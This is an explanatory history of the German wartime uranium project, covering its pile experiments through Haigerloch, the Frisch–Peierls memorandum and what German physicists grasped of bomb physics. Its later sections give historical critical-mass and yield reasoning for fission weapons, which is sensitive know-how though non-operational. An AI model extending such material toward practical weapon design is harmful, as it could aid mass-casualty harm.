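# Why the German wartime uranium project did not compress its timeline

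## What was the German uranium project, and what counted as success?

The German uranium project was a wartime research programme on nuclear fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) and its use for power and explosives. It ran from April 1939 to April 1945, when American troops captured its last experimental reactor. Its members called themselves the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, puts their number at not much more than seventy to a hundred scientists, most of them at universities and the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, Germany's leading research centres.

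Germany started from a strong position. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and when war broke out Germany had the only military research effort on it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Fission Research (1939-1945)*. Its army soon captured the world's richest supplies of uranium and of heavy water, a rare kind of water useful in reactors. Yet the project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago did in December 1942, and it never produced a design for a bomb. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

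Germany had an army office for nuclear research before the United States did, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation is a little generous in crediting it with a significant head start over the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that the physicist Enrico Fermi explained chain reactions to US naval officers on 17 March 1939, a month before anyone approached the German government.

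### The physics

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. Each such fission releases millions of times more energy than any chemical reaction, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction.

Whether a chain reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety more, then to eighty-one, and the reaction dies out after about a thousand in all. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. Neutrons are lost when a nucleus captures them without splitting, or when they escape through the surface. Escape matters less in a larger arrangement, because volume grows faster than surface area, so an arrangement must reach a minimum size before it can sustain the reaction.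 For bomb material, this minimum is expressed as the critical mass. Physicists of the 1940s often quoted k for an imaginary reactor of infinite size, as Reed notes. A reported value just above 1 therefore did not mean that the actual apparatus could sustain a chain reaction.

Neutron capture was the harder problem. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons instead of splitting. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second, and in a plain block of natural uranium the uranium-238 captures too many of them for a chain reaction to develop.

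Slow neutrons, which travel at a couple of thousand metres per second, make fission more likely relative to capture. A uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to split when it meets a slow neutron as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture one. Natural uranium holds about 140 nuclei of uranium-238 for every one of uranium-235, so among slow neutrons fission outnumbers capture by at least 1.4 to one. That narrow margin makes a reactor with natural uranium possible.

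To use it, the builder spreads lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. A neutron leaves one lump, slows down in the moderator, and then enters another lump. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and makes up about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. Wartime physicists in America called the assembly a pile because it was a heap of uranium and moderator. The Germans called it a "uranium machine".

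A pile cannot be a bomb because its reaction is far too slow, and a pile out of control melts long before it can explode. An atomic explosive has to work with fast neutrons, which requires nearly pure uranium-235 or another material that splits as easily.

There are two ways to get such a material. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 and was used for the Hiroshima bomb. Since the two isotopes behave identically in chemistry, the process has to exploit a weight difference of little more than one per cent and repeat the step many times. The second is to run a pile, where a uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron soon turns into element 93 and then into element 94, plutonium. Plutonium splits even more readily than uranium-235 and was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium, although the intense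 radioactivity makes this dangerous.

### The people and the course of events

Eight men recur throughout the story.

| Person | Position | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg | Theoretical physicist at Leipzig, Nobel laureate and co-founder of quantum mechanics | Wrote the theory of the reactor; led pile work in Leipzig and Berlin |
| Kurt Diebner | Physicist at the Army Ordnance Office, the army's weapons agency | Managed the project for the army; led a rival pile group at Gottow, near Berlin |
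| Paul Harteck | Physical chemist at Hamburg | Alerted the army in 1939; worked on enrichment and heavy water |
| Walther Bothe | Experimental physicist at Heidelberg | Measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons |
| Otto Hahn | Chemist in Berlin, co-discoverer of fission | Studied the products of fission |
| Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker | Theoretical physicist, close to Heisenberg | Suggested in 1940 that a pile could breed a new explosive element |
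| Abraham Esau | Physicist and official at the Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body | Headed the work in 1939 and again from 1942 to 1943 |
| Walther Gerlach | Experimental physicist at Munich | Succeeded Esau in January 1944 |

In December 1938 Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague then in exile in Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Robert Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. By March 1939 physicists in Paris had reported the spare neutrons, and a chain reaction was a serious possibility.

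Two sets of German scientists independently approached the state in April. At Göttingen, the physicist Georg Joos heard a colleague lecture on fission and wrote to the education ministry, which passed his letter to Esau. Esau called a meeting of experts in Berlin and began to collect uranium. Reed dates the meeting to 29 April, but *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) dates it to 24 April. Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the prospect of a very powerful explosive. Their motives were partly financial. In an interview that Kant quotes, Harteck recalled that pure science had no support in those days and said, "The War Office had the money and so we went to them."

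Harteck waited until late August for a reply. As the war began, the Army Ordnance Office pushed Esau aside, took over his uranium and summoned physicists to Berlin for meetings on 16 and 26 September. Heisenberg attended the second, and by December he had delivered the first part of his reactor theory. The army requisitioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge of it. In 1940 Germany conquered Norway, which gave the project the world's only large heavy-water plant, and Belgium, which gave Germany access to a large stock of uranium.

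The army gave up control in 1942, after deciding that the work would not produce a weapon soon enough, and the Reich Research Council took the project back. Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the scientists in early June (Kant dates the meeting to 4 June, Reed to 6 June) and approved only modest support.

Allied bombing then drove the work out of Berlin. About a third of the physics institute moved to Hechingen, in southern Germany, in the summer of 1943, and Diebner's group went to Stadtilm in Thuringia a year later. At the end of January 1945 Gerlach ordered the remaining Berlin team to leave with its uranium and heavy water. The team built its last pile in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, near Hechingen. The pile was too small to sustain a chain reaction, though it came close.

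The Alsos mission, an American unit that gathered intelligence on German nuclear work, reached Haigerloch on 23 April, and Allied officers dismantled the pile the next day. From July the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with microphones in the walls. The prisoners learned of the bombing of Hiroshima there. They included all the men in the table except Bothe and Esau.

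### A working pile and a usable bomb

Compressing a timeline means using money, priority and organisation to do in a few years what would otherwise take much longer. The American plutonium programme is an example. In December 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton proposed a timetable: a chain reaction by 1 October 1942, a pilot plant for plutonium a year after that, and useful quantities of plutonium by the end of 1944. Nobody had yet built a working pile, but each step came within about two months of its date. Fermi's pile produced a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started on 4 November 1943. By about February 1945 the production works at Hanford, in Washington state, was sending its first plutonium to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

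Whether Germany failed to do the same depends on which goal it should have reached. Accounts often conflate two goals, a self-sustaining pile and a bomb that Germany could have used in the war.

A working pile is very far from a bomb. Fermi's first pile normally ran at half a watt. A natural-uranium pile makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. At half a watt, making that much plutonium would take more than forty million years. Each of the three Hanford piles had a nominal power of 250 megawatts, five hundred million times as much, and the plutonium still needed a chemical plant to extract it and a laboratory to turn it into a weapon. If the Haigerloch pile had worked, it would have been a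 fine achievement in physics but of no military use. A bomb can also be made without a pile, by enriching uranium.

A usable bomb also had to be ready in time. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have needed several bombs by June 1944, before the Normandy landings, or by the end of that year at the latest. This is a severe standard, since the Manhattan Project would have missed even the later date by more than half a year. Its first test came in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could have met the deadline only with an aggressive plutonium programme under way by about mid-1940, and even then with little chance of success. Missing it is therefore weak evidence of incompetence. The failure to meet the first standard, one working pile at low power, is stronger evidence because that was a much smaller undertaking.

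Accounts of the project can seem contradictory when they confuse its two goals, a reactor and a bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that significant work on the project halted in June 1942, and Gottstein, in a summary of Heisenberg's wartime work, writes that the Nazi government dropped it that year. Both statements fairly describe the prospects for a bomb, but reactor work continued, with Kant counting five larger experiments in Berlin in 1944 alone. The confusion can also make the Germans look more advanced than they were. Kant judges that their results in the spring of 1942 were similar to American and British ones, but specifies that he means the reactor and not the bomb, for which the claim would be badly wrong.

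### Failing and not trying

A project can miss a goal only if somebody set it. Here too the pile and the bomb come apart.

The pile was a declared goal. The Army Ordnance Office's report of February 1942, as Popp and de Klerk describe it, called for a first self-sustaining machine as soon as enough material was available. Work on a practical power source, its military uses and an explosive would start only after that. Kant calls a self-sustaining reaction Heisenberg's primary aim during his Berlin years. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Gerlach, Harteck and Heisenberg said at Farm Hall after the war that they had not thought a bomb possible in wartime but had been convinced that a uranium machine was. The project therefore appears to have set itself this goal and missed it.

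Whether the project aimed at a bomb is less clear. Kant reports that an army official told the scientists in September 1939 that nuclear energy was of military interest, with new weapons in mind. Kant adds that it would be naïve to think they did not see a bomb as a possible result. But he also says that the programme was not at first a direct bomb programme, and no German authority ever ordered the scientists to build one. Popp and colleagues reject the word "failure" because, in their view, a German bomb programme "was never started". The project was a scientific mission to explore what fission might offer.

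Walker argues, in a passage that Popp and colleagues quote and dispute, that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on the meaning of "try". If trying meant an industrial effort on the scale that a bomb obviously required, the Nazi state did not try. If it meant working as hard as possible with the materials at hand, the scientists did. Popp and colleagues accept the first claim but reject the second. They argue that nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function, and that nobody began studying plutonium in the year and a half after it became a known possibility. This evidence concerns the bomb and shows little about how hard the same people worked on their piles, where they may still have tried in Walker's second sense.

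Even the same author has described the programme in different terms. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, writes that it "failed so spectacularly" and lists the causes, including poor coordination, low priority, infighting and the worsening war. A year later Reed co-wrote the article which argues that Germany had no bomb programme. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the review explains why the work Germany did undertake went slowly, while the article is about bomb work that Germany never undertook.

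Popp and de Klerk had earlier gone much further, arguing that the scientists and the army office deliberately put off even a self-sustaining reaction in a pile, because a visible success might have led politicians to demand a bomb. As evidence they point out that the groups never pooled their uranium and heavy water for one large experiment, and that the piles had no control rods, the neutron-absorbing bars that regulate a running reactor. The lack of control rods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Popp and de Klerk also report that Heisenberg's theory wrongly predicted that a pile would settle at a steady temperature by itself, and a physicist who believed that had less reason to build them. They concede that they cannot prove their reading, since no internal papers of the army office survive.

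Unless one accepts their view, the lack of a pile and the lack of a bomb need different kinds of explanation. People were trying to build a pile, so the reasons for their failure lie in the moderators, the materials and the way the work was divided. Because nobody decided to build a bomb, explaining its absence means looking at what the scientists understood about bombs, what they told officials, and what those officials were willing to spend in the middle of a war.

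## How far did it get, and when did it fall behind?

German groups ran 22 pile experiments between 1940 and 1945, by Popp and de Klerk's count. The Berlin institute was responsible for eleven, including the last one at Haigerloch. Six took place at Gottow, four in Leipzig and one in Hamburg. None sustained a chain reaction.

A pile too small to sustain a chain reaction can still show whether its design is promising. The experimenter puts a neutron source in the middle, usually radium mixed with beryllium, and counts the neutrons that reach the surface. If fewer arrive than the source gives off, the pile absorbs more neutrons than its fissions produce. If more arrive, a larger pile of the same kind might work. Fermi's group tested its designs in much the same way until late 1942. Each German pile is labelled with a letter for the place (B for Berlin, L for Leipzig, G for Gottow) and a number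 for the order.

### From paraffin to heavy water

Harteck made the first attempt in Hamburg in mid-1940, using dry ice as the moderator and far too little uranium. The Berlin series began that December in a small laboratory called the Virus House. According to Reed, Heisenberg and his colleague Karl Wirtz filled a cylinder 1.4 metres wide and 1.4 metres high with alternating layers of uranium oxide and paraffin wax, and lowered it into a pit of water. The second pile, B-II, held about 6.8 tonnes of oxide. Both Berlin piles absorbed more neutrons than they produced, and Heisenberg concluded that neither paraffin nor ordinary water would work as a moderator.

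The physicists kept using paraffin anyway, because heavy water was scarce and they could still compare arrangements in a pile that had a net loss of neutrons. Popp and de Klerk report that Heisenberg halved the loss twice by improving his layers step by step.

In Leipzig the physicist Robert Döpel worked on a smaller scale with the heavy water that was available. He built spheres from concentric shells of uranium and moderator, separated by aluminium, which absorbed some neutrons. Historians disagree on whether L-II and L-III were separate experiments, and on whether L-III contained uranium oxide or metal. Reed describes L-III, from the late summer and autumn of 1941, as a sphere 75 cm across with about 160 kg of heavy water and 140 kg of oxide. It showed no measurable gain.

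The L-IV experiment was the first in Germany in which more neutrons reached the surface than the source supplied. In the spring of 1942, Döpel and Heisenberg packed uranium metal powder and about 140 kg of heavy water into two aluminium hemispheres, bolted them into a sphere about 80 cm across, and sank it in a water tank. Popp and colleagues put the uranium at 570 kg, less than the three-quarters of a ton given in Reed's earlier survey.

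The gain itself is more certain than its size. Popp and de Klerk put it at 1 per cent, while Reed calls the result clear but gives no percentage. The percentage also depends on where the experimenter counts and what he compares the count with, so figures from different piles cannot easily be compared.

Döpel and Heisenberg still concluded, correctly, that enlarging the arrangement would be enough to give a machine from which energy could be drawn. They estimated that it would take about five tonnes of heavy water and ten tonnes of solid uranium metal, roughly 35 times the heavy water and 17 times the uranium they had. On 23 June 1942 L-IV exploded and burned. Both men barely escaped injury, and they lost the uranium and the heavy water. Döpel advised everyone to use solid metal from then on, and Leipzig built no more piles.

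### Plates against cubes

The shape of the uranium matters because uranium-238 captures neutrons very readily at certain intermediate speeds. Gathering the uranium into lumps makes neutrons more likely to pass through those speeds in the moderator. The outer layer of each lump also captures most of the neutrons that arrive at those speeds, which shields the uranium inside.

The official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains that a physicist with complete data could have calculated the best size, shape and spacing of the uranium lumps. Nobody had complete data, so both Germany and the United States had to experiment.

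Heisenberg favoured flat plates, which are a poor shape for the purpose. A neutron travelling along a wide plate stays in the metal for too long. In a long rod, this happens only to neutrons travelling lengthwise, and a cube has moderator on all sides. A thin plate also has a lot of surface for its volume. A plate one centimetre thick has two square centimetres of surface for every cubic centimetre of uranium, while a cube with five-centimetre edges has only 1.2.

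The rankings all put plates last but differ on whether rods or cubes are best. Popp and de Klerk rank rods first and cubes second. *A New Approach on Modeling of the B-VIII* (Pešić, 2018) quotes reports in which the German physicists concluded, from both theory and experiment, that cubes were the best form in heavy water. The disagreement may come from different purposes, since a power reactor needs channels for fuel and coolant, which suits rods, while a small test pile only has to save neutrons.

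Diebner had the idea of spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator in the first half of 1942. It was a good idea, but a French group had already tried a lattice of uranium oxide and paraffin in January 1940, and Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard were considering similar designs by that April. Diebner's first pile, G-I, in the summer of 1942, was a paraffin honeycomb with 25 tonnes of oxide in 6,802 cells. It showed no gain, as one would expect with paraffin.

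His next two piles used metal cubes with five-centimetre edges and heavy water:

| Pile | Date | Uranium | Heavy water | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-II | April 1943 | 108 cubes, about 230 kg | about 200 kg, frozen | Cubes set in the ice, inside a ball of paraffin |
| G-III | Late 1943 | 240 cubes, about 560 kg | about 590 kg, liquid | Cubes hung on fine wires in a tank |

G-II outdid every earlier German pile, and G-III outdid G-II. Reed puts the surplus of neutrons from G-III at 6 per cent.

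Heisenberg kept to plates for another year. B-VI, in the spring of 1944, held between 0.9 and 2.1 tonnes of metal plates in about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water. The team tried several spacings and found that 18 cm worked best. B-VII, late that year, surrounded a similar core with ten tonnes of graphite, which reflected escaping neutrons back inside. It performed better than any earlier experiment.

Popp and de Klerk offer a reason other than pride for Heisenberg's loyalty to plates. Plates were easier to calculate, and Heisenberg cared about an experiment mainly as a test of theory. Another physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, eventually found a way to calculate the cubes by treating them as spheres.

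How far the plates set the project back is hard to measure. The closest to a fair comparison is between B-VII, which used plates, and B-VIII, which used cubes in the same inner tank with the same graphite and about the same amount of heavy water. B-VIII came closer to a chain reaction, but it also held a fifth more uranium. Later calculations on B-VIII show that better geometry alone could not have made up for the shortage of heavy water.

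### The pile at Haigerloch

For B-VIII, in March and April 1945, the Berlin team hung 664 of the five-centimetre cubes, weighing about 1.5 tonnes in total, on 78 aluminium wires. Pešić reports that in theory the cubes should have been six to seven centimetres, but the team had a stock of Diebner's smaller ones and no time to make others. They lowered a neutron source down a central chimney, let in the heavy water a little at a time, and measured the neutrons at each level. When the tank was full, they recorded a neutron multiplication of 6.7, but the count had settled at a steady value instead of growing by itself.

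The designers had very little to stop a reaction with. Reed mentions a block of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, that someone was to throw into the pile if it got out of control. Pešić adds that some of the vertical tubes were also intended for cadmium rods, so the designers had at least thought about shutting the pile down. Neither arrangement could hold a running reactor at a steady power. Heisenberg relied on the reactor regulating itself at around 800 °C, because he assumed that hot uranium would capture more neutrons. Reed objects that neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, where this effect does not help. Fermi's first pile had ten slots for cadmium rods, any one of which could stop the reaction, and separate safety rods.

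For years the standard estimate of how close B-VIII came to criticality was from a 2009 study by the Italian nuclear engineer Giacomo Grasso and three colleagues. They used a Monte Carlo program, which follows a very large number of simulated neutrons and counts how many cause new fissions, and got a k of about 0.85. This seemed to match the German measurement closely. Below the critical point, each source neutron gives rise to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, so the measured total of 6.7 implies a k of 0.85. Grasso and his colleagues concluded that the pile had too little uranium and too little heavy water, and that its cubes were too close together. Neutrons needed to cross about 11 cm of heavy water to slow down, but the gaps were only 5 to 8 cm.

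The match was a coincidence. In *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, Park, Zhao and colleagues went back to the account that Heisenberg and Wirtz published in 1948 and found that 6.7 was a ratio of neutron counts at two places outside the core. The formula requires a different quantity, so it can't be used to convert 6.7 into k. The computer model was also flawed. To simplify the calculation, the Italian team had blended each chain of cubes with its wire and some of the heavy water into a uniform rod, which removes the advantage of keeping the uranium in lumps. When Pešić repeated the calculation, he got the same 0.85 with the blended rods and about 0.95 with separate cubes.

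Park and colleagues then modelled the pile with better data, including a density based on surviving cubes and the 96.8 per cent purity that an American laboratory measured in the captured heavy water in 1947. They got a k of 0.938. For a pile of infinite size, the model gives 1.116, very near the 1.11 that the German physicists had calculated. The mixture of uranium and heavy water was therefore good enough, but the pile was too small and lost about 16 per cent of its neutrons through leakage and capture in the reflector.

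*Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025) reaches a more favorable result using diffusion theory, which treats neutrons as a spreading cloud instead of following them individually. It puts the pile slightly below the critical point, or slightly above it with Heisenberg's own assumption about the boundary. The experiment rules out the second result. The Monte Carlo figure seems more reliable than the first, since it accounts for every cube.

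Reed reports that the chemist Klaus Mayer and colleagues analysed a surviving uranium cube in 2015 and found only naturally occurring traces of plutonium. This rules out a long run at high power, but not a brief reaction at a fraction of a watt.

The pile reached a k of 0.94. Park and colleagues find that raising it to 1 would have meant more than doubling the pile's uranium and heavy water, from 664 cubes and 1,400 litres to about 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres. Heisenberg had described a smaller shortfall. He wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough, and in 1948 that the pile needed to grow in volume by "not quite half".

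B-VIII lacked heavy water most of all, so more uranium alone would not have helped. An earlier version of the calculation, in Park's *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (2022), put k at 0.958. When Park added the 470 cubes allotted to Diebner's group to the same tank, k fell to 0.951, because the extra cubes displaced heavy water from a pile that already had too little. Even the best arrangement of all 1,134 cubes, with the 1,500 litres of heavy water that he assumed were available, reached only 0.968.

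### When the gap opened

Three years earlier the two countries had been much closer. The German pile L-IV showed its neutron surplus in about May 1942. In June or July Fermi's group in Chicago finished its ninth graphite test pile, the first in the series whose k would be above 1 if the pile were infinitely large. Both piles depended on a neutron source. Five months later Fermi's group completed CP-1, the first pile to sustain a chain reaction.

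| | L-IV, Leipzig | Exponential pile 9, Chicago | CP-1, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 1942 | June–July 1942 | 2 December 1942 |
| Moderator | About 140 kg of heavy water | About 32 tonnes of graphite | About 350 tonnes of graphite |
| Uranium | About 570 kg of metal | Unknown; a similar pile that spring held 3.9 tonnes of oxide | 5.6 tonnes of metal and 36 tonnes of oxide |
| Result | More neutrons than the source supplied | k of 1.004 at infinite size | Self-sustaining, k of about 1.0006 |

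Popp and colleagues say that in one sense the two programmes ran roughly in parallel until about mid-1942. Alvin Weinberg and Lothar Nordheim, physicists in the American programme, later judged the German approach to reactors "in no way inferior to ours". Popp and de Klerk point out that this praise covered only some aspects of reactor physics. They also say that American experiments were already achieving higher neutron multiplication in the spring of 1942.

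The tonnages in the table exaggerate the American lead that summer. Heavy water slows neutrons in about half the distance that graphite needs, so a heavy-water pile can be far smaller. It is fairer to compare each pile's material with the amount that a working pile of its type needed. L-IV held about 4 per cent of the heavy water that Park and colleagues consider the minimum for a pile of cubes, and exponential pile 9 held about 9 per cent of the graphite in CP-1. Both groups were still far from a working reactor. Fermi had the rest of the graphite by December, but the German programme had about 40 per cent of the minimum heavy water when the war ended.

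Raw uranium was a smaller part of the difference than it might seem. Popp and colleagues name the 6.8 tonnes of oxide in the Virus House as the largest load in any German pile, but Reed's survey gives 25 tonnes for G-I, which is more than half the combined weight of uranium and oxide in CP-1. Diebner had this material in the summer of 1942, but he put it in paraffin, where no amount of it could have sustained a reaction.

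The American group was also learning faster. Its first exponential pile, early in 1942, had a k of 0.87, with the oxide packed in iron cans. Removing the cans, pressing the oxide into lumps and driving out moisture raised k to 0.918. Purer oxide raised it above 1 by the summer, and better materials brought it to about 1.04 by November. Fermi's group built 29 of these piles in less than a year. The Leipzig group did four experiments in about a year and a half, with a staff of Döpel, his wife Klara (a lawyer) and one technician. Fermi remarked in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his report on CP-1, that such an experiment needs a large number of physicists.

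June 1942, when the Germans lost L-IV, is a natural date for when they fell behind. For the next ten months they tested only paraffin piles, none of which could have sustained a chain reaction at any size. In that time Fermi's team built CP-1, laying graphite around the clock in two shifts from 16 November. As the pile grew, Fermi plotted the neutron count and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The team then took the pile apart and rebuilt it outside Chicago as CP-2, which was running by 20 March 1943. The next German pile with heavy water, Diebner's G-II, followed in April.

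After that the gap in materials became very large. By November 1943 X-10, the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, was running, with room for about 100 tonnes of uranium metal, more than 60 times the load of B-VIII. The German programme was well behind even in heavy-water piles. In May 1944 the Americans started CP-3, which used about 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and 2.5 tonnes of uranium and normally ran at 300 kilowatts. That same spring Heisenberg's group in Berlin was still testing how far apart to space its uranium plates, in 1.5 tonnes of heavy water.

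## Did the German physicists know how a bomb would work?

Building a bomb also required its own theory of how a nuclear explosion proceeds and how much material it takes. In September 1939 the army asked Heisenberg to set out the theory of using nuclear energy, and he responded with two reports, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940.

The reports were impressive as a theory of the reactor. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, went through the equations. Heisenberg assumed that neutrons diffuse through uranium much as heat spreads through metal. He imagined a neutron source at the centre of a sphere and calculated the ratio of neutrons leaving the sphere to neutrons emitted by the source. For a sphere of radius R inside a thick jacket that reflects neutrons, this ratio is 1/cos(R/l), where l is a length that depends on the material.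 The ratio grows without limit as R approaches about 1.57 times l, the radius at which the reaction no longer needs a source.

Heisenberg devoted about half a page out of 42 to the explosive. He wrote that it would require almost pure uranium-235 and would be several powers of ten stronger than the strongest known explosives. He gave no mass for it and did not describe how the explosion would develop. Popp and colleagues read the passage as a vague sketch of an exploding reactor, and Heisenberg's reason for requiring almost pure uranium-235 supports their reading.

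### Why a bomb needs fast neutrons

In pure uranium-235, a fast neutron causes the next fission after about a hundred-millionth of a second. If every fission leads to two more, 80 doublings split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram. That takes less than a millionth of a second, so the metal has little time to fly apart. Slow neutrons travel at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of fast ones, and a moderator must first slow them down. A bomb that relied on them would heat up, vaporise and scatter before much of the uranium had split.

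Purity matters because uranium-238 hardly ever splits unless the neutron that hits it has an energy of about a million electronvolts or more. Many neutrons drop below that energy after a collision or two, and the uranium-238 then takes up room in the metal without adding to the explosion.

Heisenberg gave a different reason. He wrote that even a little uranium-238 would capture the neutrons at its resonance, the intermediate speed at which it absorbs them most readily. Popp and de Klerk point out that the neutrons in a bomb move much faster than this. Heisenberg had reached the correct requirement by reasoning from an effect that is a problem in reactors but not in bombs.

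Paul Müller, a young theorist at the Berlin institute, took the idea further in May 1940. According to the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, whom Meyer and Schwarz quote, Müller's paper on uranium as an explosive called for at least 70 per cent more atoms of uranium-235 than of uranium-238, with water to slow the neutrons. Such a device would have been a runaway reactor. Meyer and Schwarz object that the idea was Müller's alone, because Heisenberg's demand for almost pure uranium-235 implies fast neutrons. That inference is weak, since the reason Heisenberg gave for purity applies only to neutrons that are slowing down. The army later conscripted Müller, and he was dead by the spring of 1942.

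Physicists outside Germany were confused too. Popp and colleagues report that in late 1939 most of those who thought about a bomb expected it to use slow neutrons. In May 1939, a French group had applied for a patent on a bomb. Its design correctly kept the material in separate parts until detonation, but it also included a moderator. As late as May 1941, an American committee under Arthur Compton was still describing slow-neutron bombs. Heisenberg's half-page was therefore no worse than most thinking of its time, though two physicists in Birmingham would soon do much better.

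### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Robert Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were both Jewish refugees. Frisch, Meitner's nephew, was born in Austria. Peierls was born in Germany and, according to Todorov's *Werner Heisenberg*, had been Heisenberg's student. In 1939 Peierls published a formula for the critical mass of a material that sustains a chain reaction with fast neutrons, but he put no numbers into it. According to ANS's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him around February 1940 what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

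Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned as follows:

1. Uranium-235 splits when neutrons of any speed hit it, so a pure piece needs no moderator.
2. They assumed a fission cross section of 10 barns and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. On those figures a neutron travels 2.6 cm on average before it splits a nucleus.
3. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and nuclei do not deflect neutrons, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.
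4. Anything larger would explode, so about one kilogram seemed a suitable size for a bomb.

They also estimated the energy released before the expanding metal stops the reaction. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) gives their formula as E ≈ 0.2 M (R/τ)² (√(R/R_c) − 1), where M is the mass, R the radius, R_c the critical radius, and τ roughly the time in which the neutrons multiply. The energy is zero for a sphere of exactly the critical size and rises quickly as the radius increases. Their estimate was about 10,000 tons of TNT.

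Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The modern value for a bare sphere is about 46 kg. Most of the error came from the cross section they used, which *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) describes as twenty times larger than the value known in 1940. They had apparently overlooked a measurement by the American physicist Merle Tuve. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the discrepancy and realised that the true mass must be larger, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

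Frisch and Peierls made a second mistake, which worked in the opposite direction. They left out the fact that nuclei deflect many neutrons and so keep them in the metal for longer. Without this effect, the same formula gives roughly 200 kg, which is too high, even with the metal's true density and the correct distance of about 17 cm that a neutron travels in uranium-235 before it causes a fission. Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, still considers their analysis fundamentally sound.

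Officials could act on the memorandum because part of it was written for them. That part compares the energy of the bomb with 1,000 tons of dynamite and predicts that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city. It also argues that the best answer to an enemy with such a weapon would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The memorandum went to a government committee on air warfare. A reader without any physics could see what the weapon would do, how little material it seemed to need, and that the next step was to find out whether anyone could separate a kilogram of uranium-235. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), Britain had set up the MAUD Committee by the middle of 1940, under the physicist George Thomson, to study enrichment, reactors and the properties of uranium-235. Its findings later helped persuade the US government to act.

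Frisch and Peierls had done the work in a few days without being asked. Popp and colleagues regard the lack of similar work in Germany as the greatest obstacle to a bomb programme there.

Heisenberg was close to being able to write a theory of the bomb. Meyer and Schwarz show that his reactor equations already contain the critical radius of a bomb. He only had to replace the values for slow neutrons with those for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, and even crude guesses at those values would have suggested that a bomb might be feasible. Meyer and Schwarz also reject Rose's claim that Heisenberg's 1939 report defines critical mass wrongly, because Rose had mistaken the neutrons from the source for neutrons produced by fission. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein told Meyer and Schwarz that Heisenberg clearly could have calculated the critical mass, but didn't.

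### Plutonium, and what Heisenberg told officials in 1942

In the summer of 1940 von Weizsäcker suggested to the Army Ordnance Office that a pile could supply an explosive without enrichment. He meant element 93, which he expected to split as readily as uranium-235.

He had stopped at element 93, one element too early. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, California, had found that element 93 decays within days into the long-lived element 94. Their paper was the last on fission to appear in America during the war, and the journal reached Berlin in July or August. Anyone who knew the current theory of fission could infer that element 94 was the likely explosive. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the Uranverein, outlined a reactor for producing it.

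On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg told senior officials, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, that a running pile would produce element 94, very probably an explosive "of equally unimaginable force" to uranium-235 and much easier to obtain. His account of uranium-235 had also improved. In the pure isotope, he said, every neutron that does not escape causes another fission after one or more collisions. Once the piece is large enough for few neutrons to escape, it releases its energy in a fraction of a second. He mentioned neither a moderator nor resonance. The historian David Cassidy, who introduced the published translation, considers the lecture accurate on bomb physics in all essentials, as far as it goes. Heisenberg gave no figure for the uranium-235 needed, only "a certain amount".

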